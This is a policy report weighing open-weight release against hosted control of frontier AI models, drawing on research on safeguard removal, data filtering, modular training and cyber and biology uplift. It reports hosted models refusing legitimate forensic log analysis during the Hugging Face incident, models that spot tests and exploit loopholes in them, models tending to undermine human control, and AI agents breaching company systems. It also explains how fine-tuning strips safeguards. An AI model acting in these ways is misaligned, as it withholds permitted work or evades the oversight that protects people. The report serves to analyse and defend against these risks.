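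Accelerationists reject the idea that slowing down would help. In March 2026, Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, a16z crypto, hosted a debate between Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who promotes "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, under the name Beff Jezos. Verdon runs Extropic, which is developing AI chips, so he would have a commercial reason to oppose locks on AI hardware. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) sums up e/acc as the view that progress is the only path forward and should go faster. According to a brief report by Coinlive, Buterin said that AI with general human-level abilities would be safer if it arrived in eight years instead of four. He thought a four-year delay worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable. But he also questioned whether humanity was able to choose the eight-year path, and the soft pause depends on that ability.

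Even a well-timed pause might not help with what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make once somebody knew how. If none exist, he finds d/acc very sensible. If some do, he thinks the only workable protection is for nobody to learn them, which better defences would not achieve. An open-weight model able to work out such a recipe would be dangerous on a single laptop, and the soft pause deliberately leaves laptops running. The harm would therefore have to be prevented before the developer published the weights.

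## Safety researchers' argument that release cannot be undone

The safety researchers who are wary of publishing the most capable models think that developers often won't learn of a harm in time to prevent it before publication. Their argument holds even if a published model and a hosted one are equally dangerous on the day of release, because when somebody later discovers a danger, only the developer of the hosted model can do much about it.

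### Dangers that appear after release

Developers test AI models before releasing them. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him alongside an admission by Anthropic from the same month. After extensive testing, the company could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state build weapons of mass destruction. It warned that it might soon be unable to rule out the next level of danger at all.

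Bengio and colleagues observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

Even a perfect test would measure only what people could do with the model when it was tested. According to Casper and colleagues, a little extra training or more step-by-step reasoning can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. Someone may work out how to do this months after the developer finishes testing.

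Some problems have come to light after release, including GPT-4o's flattery and the Fable jailbreak. Neither was a catastrophe, and two cases are too few to estimate how often a grave danger will emerge only later, but they do show that careful developers miss problems.

A developer that hosts its model can patch it, monitor its use or withdraw it, but can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The developer can supply filters with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that the user can trivially switch them off. The user can also retrain the model to comply with requests it used to refuse. Because anyone can share an altered copy, one skilled person can remove the safeguards for many people who could not have done it themselves.

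Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

Developers of open-weight models admit that release cannot be undone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can always open a closed model later but can never close an open one. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models and would lose business if governments restricted open weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button". The signatories of the open letter that Nvidia organised in July 2026 conceded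 much the same. Both sides therefore accept that release is irreversible but disagree about how much that matters.

The inability to undo a release may matter less because a kill switch protects people only if somebody finds the danger and is willing to act on it. A developer may not notice misuse, or may be reluctant to withdraw a profitable product. But a developer with a switch can at least be persuaded, sued or ordered to use it.

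Another reason is that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, though they warn against treating this as evidence of safety. Their warning seems a little too strict. Years of downloads without a catastrophe are some evidence that those models are safe, but much weaker evidence that models with new capabilities would be.

Publishing also has benefits that a developer forgoes by waiting, such as outside scrutiny, privacy and versions in languages that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the extra risk. Irreversibility is therefore a weak reason to withhold a small model that checks spreadsheets, but a much stronger reason to withhold a frontier model whose developer doesn't yet know what the model can do.

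### Amodei's alternative to a ban

Dario Amodei accepts that nobody can withdraw published weights, but he doesn't want governments to prohibit them. In a statement Anthropic published in late July 2026, he responded to Nvidia's letter and to reports that US officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Some critics had accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its sales. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

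His main fear, which has little to do with openness, is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to dominate other countries or repress its own people. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trains in secret for the army and never publishes.

He ranks misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks second, along with models that have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may carry more risk in these cases, because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and they "cannot be withdrawn" after release. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using them would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

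Amodei instead supports tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would take place before release and cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. He wants to use the results to determine whether open models are more dangerous. He says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because it too would suffer from biological weapons made with AI.

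This position is more moderate than the one many critics attribute to Anthropic, but it has a gap. If tests cannot show that a model is safe, some dangerous models will pass. Only a hosted model's developer can correct the mistake afterwards, so the same test result leaves more risk with an open model. That is a reason to require open models to pass by a wider margin. Amodei's statement doesn't ask for this, but Tse and colleagues do, arguing that an open-weight developer has hardly any safeguards left after release. Z.AI, which publishes its models, has put its name to this stricter standard.

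A mandatory test must also have consequences for models that fail. The developer of a hosted model can add filters, restrict the model to vetted customers and try again. Those remedies don't work once weights are published, so an open model that failed might have to stay closed. Andreessen Horowitz could fairly call this one of its "bans in disguise", though it is narrower than a ban on all open models, and the government would have to give evidence about each model.

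### How well safeguards survive publication

The case for keeping a switch would be much weaker if developers could build safeguards that users could not remove, a property researchers call tamper resistance. So far, most safeguards added after a model's main training have very little of it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with special defences, and all 21 lost their safeguards in at least one test.

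New defences have also tended to perform worse in independent tests than their inventors reported. Inventors often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences held for only several hundred steps when independent teams attacked them.

A developer can still test what its model could do if somebody removed the safeguards. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff played the attacker. They assumed the attacker had technical experts, good training software and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but could not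 build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

The safeguards did not survive. The retrained model refused almost no dangerous requests and kept its general abilities. OpenAI's decision therefore rested on how capable the model was without them:

- In biology, the altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's own benchmarks and lost to it on the others. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.
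- On four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model.
- In hacking, no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal safety group judged the altered gpt-oss to be below "High" too, for both biology and hacking. OpenAI then published the weights.

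OpenAI was judging its own product, but it asked the right question and reported its results in unusual detail. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because they used fairly small sets of training examples and simple tools. They also compared their altered version of gpt-oss with unaltered rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over them than it was.

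They also warn against considering only marginal risk. Each open model in a series might be only slightly more capable than the last and pass a test of marginal risk, yet together the models could give everyone access to dangerous capabilities. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

The main limit on the result is that gpt-oss was acceptable because it was weak, and models have improved a great deal since August 2025. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026), an agreed list of research priorities with over 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that AI now outperforms experts with doctorates on some benchmarks of dangerous biology and chemistry. It also reports that people can consistently get around the safeguards on models with these abilities. OpenAI could not count on a similar result if it repeated its tests on a frontier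 model today.

### Models that never learned

A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Safety training after the fact mostly suppresses knowledge the model already has, and further training can bring that knowledge back.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained some on the full set of documents and others on a set without documents that might teach dangerous biology. To filter the set, a program searched every document for listed words such as "pathogen". The strictest filter dropped any document with at least two of these words, about 8% of the total. A gentler version sent suspicious documents to a second program that checked whether they were really dangerous. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing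 power as training.

The researchers then simulated an attack by training the finished models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biological-threat material over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the usual safeguards. They also did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to biology.

This is the best published result for a safeguard that has to survive without its developer. One weakness is that, when given a passage containing the answer, a filtered model could use it about as well as an unfiltered one. An attacker could therefore give the model a scientific paper or let it search the web. A second safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous material, helped, but nothing the researchers tried withstood hostile training combined with supplied information. O'Brien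 and colleagues reply that a model adds little if the attacker can easily find the information. This is less reassuring if the model understands the information better than the attacker does.

The attack also took little computing power, about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anybody able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They hope good training material will be harder to get than computing power, because the research dataset behind their tests, together with related ones, cost over $200,000 to make. That expense might stop an amateur but would not stop a government or a well-funded group.

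The researchers used small models that were not competitive with others of the same size, and they measured knowledge with multiple-choice and similar questions, not practical tasks. Also teaching the models false biology did not strengthen the defence. Filtering seems much better at removing specialised knowledge than at removing bad tendencies such as writing abusive text.

OpenAI had less success. It roughly halved the material it used from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Perhaps the remaining half was enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues caution that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them properly.

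### Removable knowledge

Filtering has an obvious cost for legitimate users, since a vaccine researcher may need the virology that the filter removed. A developer could train one model with virology and another without, but few could afford to train a frontier model twice. In his July statement, Amodei pointed to recent work on modular training as a possible answer. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe the method, which AE Studio developed in collaboration with Anthropic. It works as follows:

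1. The developer adds a small extra module to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject, such as virology.
2. The main part of the model learns from ordinary text in the usual way.
3. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the main part learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module.
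4. After training, the developer can delete the module for the public and keep it for approved laboratories.

Roland and colleagues compared this with training a separate filtered model for every combination they needed. They scored each model by how much of an ordinary model's training it would take to do equally well, so a score of 1 means no loss. In a small experiment with children's stories, their method scored 0.95 on topics they wanted to keep, against 0.96 for separate filtered models. On one topic they wanted to remove, it scored 0.61 against 0.65. (The scores on removed topics stay well above zero because general knowledge of English helps a model predict any story.)

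They then trained models on real text about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. The method again nearly matched filtering, and producing five versions took a fifth of the training compute. It did better than filtering when half the training documents had no subject labels, which matters because nobody can label everything on the internet correctly. Across seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removed subjects were harder to recover in larger models.

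A developer could publish a model's weights without its dangerous modules and keep a hosted version that has them. The public would get a useful model that nobody could take away, and the developer could still shut off the riskiest abilities. Biosecurity researchers have suggested similar divisions. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' abilities in biology, recommends offering some sensitive abilities only to certain users and suppressing help with evading DNA-synthesis screening for everyone.

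But the evidence is preliminary. Roland and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore a missing subject with about half a million tokens; O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help someone carry out an experiment, and they don't know what would happen if a developer turned such a model into a chatbot. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any Claude model on sale and may never do so.

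The harmful uses of some knowledge may also be impossible to separate from the helpful ones. A model that knew nothing about security flaws would have been safe from the Fable jailbreak, but it could not have helped people repair those flaws.

Both methods also require the developer to know in advance which subjects are dangerous. They are well worth having because they may greatly reduce the harm from threats that people already worry about. But they do nothing about dangers that nobody thought of before release, and those are the dangers for which a developer most needs a switch.

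### Publishing in stages

A developer can reduce this problem by hosting a model for a while before publishing it. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a small group tries the model first and more people get access as the developer learns about its risks. Özcan and colleagues likewise reject a simple choice between open and closed, and want developers to publish a model only with credible evidence that they can manage its risks.

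Meta did something similar when it sold Muse Spark 1.2 as a hosted model before publishing the weights. Its reasons were probably partly commercial, but the delay gave users and outside testers time to find problems while Meta could still fix them. It would not have exposed every danger, because people can change a downloaded model in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow. A hosted stage is therefore a poor test of how the model behaves after retraining.

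Developers can also let users run part of a model. In a split deployment, the user's computer does some of the calculations and the developer's server does the rest. This might protect the user's privacy, but the developer could still stop the model by turning off its part, so the user would be as exposed to a cutoff as with a hosted model. Casper and colleagues add that sending data back and forth makes these systems slow, and that nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part. They consider split deployment a possible step toward publication rather than a substitute for it.

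### What a switch is worth

Whether a developer should keep its kill switch depends on how likely the developer is to need it and how likely someone is to abuse it. The following simple calculation illustrates the disagreement. Both the example and its numbers were invented for this report.

Suppose that a developer is deciding whether to publish a frontier model or keep hosting it. The expected value of keeping the switch is:

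p × L × (T − t) × (1 − s)

Here p is the chance that a grave danger appears after release, and L is the harm it would do each year. T is the number of years the harm would last if nobody could stop the model, and t is the number of years until a developer with a switch would shut it down. The variable s is the share of the harm that would happen anyway because attackers could use other models.

The expected harm from keeping the switch is q × A, where q is the chance that somebody abuses it and A is the harm that abuse would do.

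Suppose p is 0.1, L is $10 billion, T is five years and t is half a year. If attackers had no other model to use, s would be zero and the switch would be worth 0.1 × $10 billion × 4.5, or $4.5 billion. If q is 0.05 and A is $20 billion, the expected cost of abuse is $1 billion. The developer should then keep the switch unless s exceeds about 0.78, because above that level other models would allow so much of the harm that the switch would be worth less than $1 billion.

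The answer changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Value of the switch if s is zero | Expected cost of abuse | Keep the switch until s passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.5 billion | $1 billion | 0.78 |
| The chance of a grave danger falls to 0.05 | $2.25 billion | $1 billion | 0.56 |
| Shutdown takes three years | $2 billion | $1 billion | 0.50 |
| Abuse would do $100 billion of harm | $4.5 billion | $5 billion | Never worth keeping |

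The second row shows why filtering and staged release are useful even to people who favour open weights, since halving the chance of a grave surprise would make publication easier to justify. The third shows that a switch loses much of its value if the developer is slow to notice a danger or unwilling to act. The last roughly matches Zuckerberg and Buterin's fear that control over AI might be so valuable to whoever seized it that even a small chance of abuse would outweigh the protection.

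The calculation leaves out the other benefits of publishing. If research, competition and privacy were worth another $2 billion, the cost of keeping the switch would rise to $3 billion, and the developer should publish once s passed 0.33. The calculation also treats s as fixed, although it will probably rise as rivals catch up. Nobody has good estimates of any of these quantities for a real frontier model. But people who think irreversibility settles the matter are assuming that s is low and abuse is unlikely, and those who think concentrated power settles it are assuming the reverse.

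The calculation works worst for a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer and users did not intend. The harm might have no natural end, so there would be no sensible figure for T. A developer could shut down a hosted model that had not copied itself elsewhere. If people had already downloaded the model, some would miss or disbelieve the warning, so nobody could stop it everywhere. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues say that models' tendency to undermine human control is already a major problem for safety testing, and they regard it as an early warning. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. They say they will add it if such evidence appears, but the evidence might come from a model that thousands of people have already copied. Open weights also help outside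 researchers study misalignment, which counts in favour of publishing.

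## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published, but this would matter much less if the model helped defenders more than attackers. Open-source advocates mostly expect that it will. Safety researchers expect this to vary by field, with attackers sometimes benefiting more. The dispute is about the offence-defence balance, military theorists' term for whether a widely available technology helps attackers or defenders more.

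Krikorian writes that openness has consistently favoured defenders, because they outnumber attackers and coordinate better. Zuckerberg draws a similar lesson from open-source software in Meta's August essay, and Nvidia's letter does too. But publishing a model that finds faults exposes those in everybody's software, including programs that nobody maintains any more, whereas publishing a web server's code exposes only the faults in that server.

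Zhang sets out the case that attackers benefit more, since they need only one way in and defenders have to guard all of them. AI tools also still make too many mistakes for defenders to trust them fully in the systems that attackers are most likely to target, while attackers can tolerate frequent failures. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. Amodei, in Anthropic's July statement, thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

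The main cybersecurity cases of 2026 mostly involved hosted models:

| Case | Model | Hosted or open | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox repairs | Mythos Preview | Hosted, for vetted users | Found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed |
| Anthropic's public ledger | Anthropic's models | Hosted | Found thousands of flaws, most not yet fixed |
| PHP emergency | OpenAI and Google models | Probably hosted | Helped researchers find two critical flaws |
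| UK network tests | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Hosted, with safeguards off | Took over a simulated company network |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Several OpenAI models | Hosted or unreleased | Broke into the company's systems |
| Defence of Hugging Face | GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | Worked out what the attacker had done |

When a hosted model helps a defender, this shows that AI is useful for defence, but the defender got that help without published weights. Only the last row is direct evidence for publishing weights.

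### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Krikorian reports that the Firefox team used early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 bugs in a single release. This is a good argument for giving defenders strong models early, which a restricted release can do. But Anthropic can't vet every organisation that has software to protect. Mozilla is also unusually well placed to use such a model, because it has paid engineers who know the code and users whose browsers mostly update automatically.

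Elsewhere, repairs lag far behind disclosures. According to Krikorian, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects by late May 2026, and the projects had patched 97 of them, or about 6%. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported a November count of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws listed as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of the total were therefore listed as fixed. If the two counts are comparable, maintainers fixed around 20 flaws a month between late May and November, and would need some twenty years to clear the list at that rate. The situation is probably better than this suggests, since maintainers may fix flaws without the ledger being updated, and Krikorian notes that most of the flaws he counted are not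 working exploits.

Krikorian concludes that the scarce resource is the capacity to sort and patch flaws, and he treats this as a reason to keep the models available. It is also a reason to worry about publishing them. If finding a flaw takes minutes and repairing it takes months, an attacker with the same model has months to exploit it. The maintainer has to check the report, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and wait for users to install it. AI can help write the repair, but a factory may still delay installing it because doing so means stopping its machines.

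An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web (2026) in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Both companies offer their strongest models only as hosted services. Word of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, according to TechTarget (2026) in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK (2026) reported no known mass exploitation at that point in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

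Defenders won that race, though not comfortably, because well-intentioned people ran the audit first. If an equally capable model had been free to download, anyone could have run the same audit without a developer watching, and which side found the flaws first would have depended on how many people each had looking. Krikorian is probably right that more of the people examining PHP would have been defenders, since so much of the web relies on it. He is probably wrong about the control software of a small water company, which perhaps nobody audits.

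### Break-ins without an expert

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether frontier models can carry out a whole attack and not just find a flaw. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulated attacks. Krikorian writes that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten tries, compared with three for Mythos Preview.

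The institute reported a much stronger result on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two models took over a simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was hardened, and the institute had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never taken over the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Some conditions favoured the attacker, since nobody was defending the network and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start.

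Both models are hosted, but the institute tested them with their safeguards off. Anyone who strips the safeguards from a published model puts it in much the same state, so the result is more relevant to open weights than it first seems. An attacker using the hosted version has to get past OpenAI's filters and may lose the account partway through the attack. If OpenAI published the weights, an attacker who could rent enough hardware would face neither problem.

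The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and found clearer limits. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, describes a model that consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities, and concludes that its offensive use could endanger real systems. But the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, and it scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

Wide access to an AI model that can find security gaps could easily make a bank safer and a village school less safe. A bank with well-maintained systems and a security team on duty all night would use the model to find and close its own gaps. The school has no such team, and attackers could use the same model against it. Averages over all organisations would hide this difference, as do general claims about whether openness favours attackers or defenders.

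### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best case for open weights comes from a July 2026 attack in which the defender first tried hosted models and found them of little use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. AI agents carried out the whole campaign in many thousands of separate actions. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack.

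The staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had touched. They first gave the work to hosted models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused a large part of it because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released about a month earlier, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company.

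Zuckerberg somewhat misdescribes the incident as one in which a company relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with the forensic analysis but does not say that the model patched anything. It also writes that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advises other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack. This advice serves Hugging Face's interests, since its business depends on the open-model community, but its reasons are sound.

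Developers of hosted models could meet part of the need by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. This would not help a company that had not applied before a break-in, and an approved company would still be sending stolen passwords to an outside firm while it responded. A private installation, such as the one the Pentagon has for Claude Gov, would keep the data in-house, but few companies could get one. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job without being the strongest model available, so the case supports publishing capable models but is weaker evidence that anyone needs to publish the most capable ones.

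Keeping a model's weights private does not stop it from doing harm. When Hugging Face wrote its account, it did not know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. It was neither. Fortune reports that OpenAI acknowledged that a combination of its own models had driven the incident, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, writes that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems during the year.

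### A fair test for cybersecurity

The Hugging Face case shows that a company under attack does better with an open model than without one. But publishing a model also gives it to attackers. Judging whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more requires comparing what happens when both sides have the model with what happens when neither does, and no single incident allows that comparison.

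A testing institute could measure whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. It might copy the networks of forty ordinary organisations, from banks to schools, and keep their usual staff and delays in installing updates. In half the trials, attackers and defenders would both have the strongest open-weight model, with its safeguards removed. In the other half, both would have only hosted models with the normal safeguards. Comparing the number of break-ins would show whether publishing that open-weight model helped defenders more, as Krikorian argues, or attackers. If the open-weight model led to fewer break-ins at banks but more at schools, which seems the most likely outcome, a developer would have good reason to keep such a model hosted until the schools' software suppliers had used it to fix their software.

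The trials would need repeating as models improved. Zuckerberg's firmest prediction is about a time when most code is verifiably secure, so a bad result now would not disprove it. How quickly maintainers work through lists such as Anthropic's would be a fair measure of how close that time is.

### Biology: a fast attack and a slow vaccine

Amodei is more worried about biology, where he fears that capable models may be able to weaponise pandemic-level viruses quickly, using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US government's emergency programme for Covid vaccines. Scientists designed the leading vaccines within weeks, but most of the time went on testing, making and distributing them, and a more capable model speeds up those steps much less than it speeds up design.

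Zuckerberg bases his reply on a preference for restricting physical materials, which he expects to be easier to control than knowledge. If every way to make a weapon requires something a supplier can refuse to sell, publishing a model that can describe the steps does limited damage.

This disagreement is partly factual. Amodei assumes that the materials are widely available, while Zuckerberg assumes that governments can restrict them. Each might be right about different weapons. But Zuckerberg is recommending that governments adopt these controls, and they might do so only after the weights are public. His premise that knowledge is so hard to control once it has spread is also awkward for him, because it implies that the easiest time to control it is before publication.

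Cybersecurity and biology also have different defenders. Every organisation with a computer has to protect it, so no developer could vet them all. A much smaller number of laboratories, companies and health agencies develop vaccines and watch for outbreaks, and a developer could give most of them access to a hosted model. Restricting a model therefore hinders defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. It still hinders some, particularly virologists in poor countries whom no American company has heard of. Zuckerberg argues that spreading scientific ability should reduce harm in the long run, and he points to the open-source models of cells and proteins from Biohub, the research organisation he started with his wife. But specialised tools can also be risky. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the survey by Bengio and colleagues, 23% of the best-performing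 biological AI tools have high potential for misuse.

### How much a model helps a novice

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports a December 2025 finding by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the research organisation RAND that current models can guide users through technical processes needed to develop biological weapons. It also cites a warning from CNAS, a Washington think tank, that AI could speed up the process by troubleshooting failed experiments. Correct guidance is worrying, but it does not show how much more someone can do with the model than without it, which is known as uplift. A novice might be unable to follow the guidance, or might have found it in a textbook.

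OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss came a little closer to practical work because some questions covered tacit knowledge, the know-how that experienced laboratory workers seldom write down. Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below a closed OpenAI model on these questions, and that the best models came within five points of human experts' estimated score. Still, answering questions about laboratory problems, such as a contaminated sample, is easier than preventing those problems while doing the work.

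An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Researchers recruit people without laboratory training, randomly assign them to work with or without a model, and count how many in each group complete a harmless stand-in for the task. A trial meant to inform a decision about open weights must give one group a model without safeguards, because an attacker would remove them.

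Such a trial also has to be large. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone and 10% succeed when they also have the model. At the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they found no difference with 50 people per group, they would have learned little, and a developer should not treat that result as clearance to publish.

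A trial of the right size could resolve much of the dispute for the model it tested. If novices with the unguarded model did no better than novices with the internet, there would be much less reason to share Amodei's fear about untrained attackers. Malicious biologists start with more skill, so assessing the risk from them would need a separate trial. If the novices with the model did much better, the case for publishing it would depend on Zuckerberg's physical controls. Governments can test those controls by having investigators pose as customers and try to buy restricted materials. If the investigators repeatedly succeeded, that would show that the controls could not yet offset the help the model gave attackers.

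### Recorded misuse of open-weight models

The clearest recorded harm from open weights is still the synthetic child sexual abuse material that people make with altered image models. For text models, there is better evidence that unguarded versions are available than of how people use them. ThreatDown, which sells security software, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their uploaders label "guardrail-free", according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. SecureWorld cautions that the finding helps ThreatDown market its products. The count shows that unguarded models are easy to find, but it does not measure what people do with them, and a security team might want one for the same reason that Hugging Face wanted GLM-5.2.

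Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram for *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, and they said they had begun using AI years earlier. She also reports that in November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four are hosted services, so the safeguards that are supposed to justify developers keeping control are failing, though the developers can at least tighten them after reading the audit. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's overall effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

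In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Juelich, Casper and two colleagues. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack, and ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Casper told Pazzanese that they count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. He thinks the first one will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

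Casper's prediction is consistent with most of the ways such an attack could happen. It implies that open models are riskier than well-guarded hosted ones, but not that they are riskier than badly guarded hosted ones, and the audit of the four chatbots suggests that many hosted models may be badly guarded. An attack using a well-guarded hosted model would count against the prediction.

The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has concentrated on open models. In 2025 it announced a project to map how malicious groups could obtain AI and what policies might prevent this (*Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Lopez Conte (2026) argues in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* that the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state groups is a growing risk and that policy has not kept pace. A download is the simplest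 route for such a group because it requires neither theft nor a false identity. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* likewise expects AI capabilities to spread through both traditional and new channels. It judges that more frequent conflict outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, but stresses how uncertain this is, especially for biological attacks.

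These forecasts rest mainly on what models can do and what violent groups want, with few confirmed cases behind them. The shortage of cases offers only limited reassurance, because misuse of a downloaded model, unlike misuse of a hosted one, leaves no records with the developer. Police and security firms could help fill this gap in the evidence by reporting, after each serious incident, which model the attacker used and whether it was running on the attacker's own machines. Sometimes they won't be able to tell. Hugging Face had a log of 17,000 events and still could not identify the model that had attacked it. OpenAI identified the model, but no developer could have done so if the attacker had been running a downloaded one.

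## What one developer's switch achieves when similar models are public

When a developer shuts down a hosted model, attackers lose access to it, but they may be able to download another that does the same job. If they can, the shutdown protects almost nobody. If the best open-weight model is several months behind, the shutdown protects people for roughly that long. In the earlier calculation of a switch's value, s was the share of the harm that would happen even with a shutdown. Nobody can observe s directly, but researchers can measure the capability lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one.

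### How researchers measure the lag

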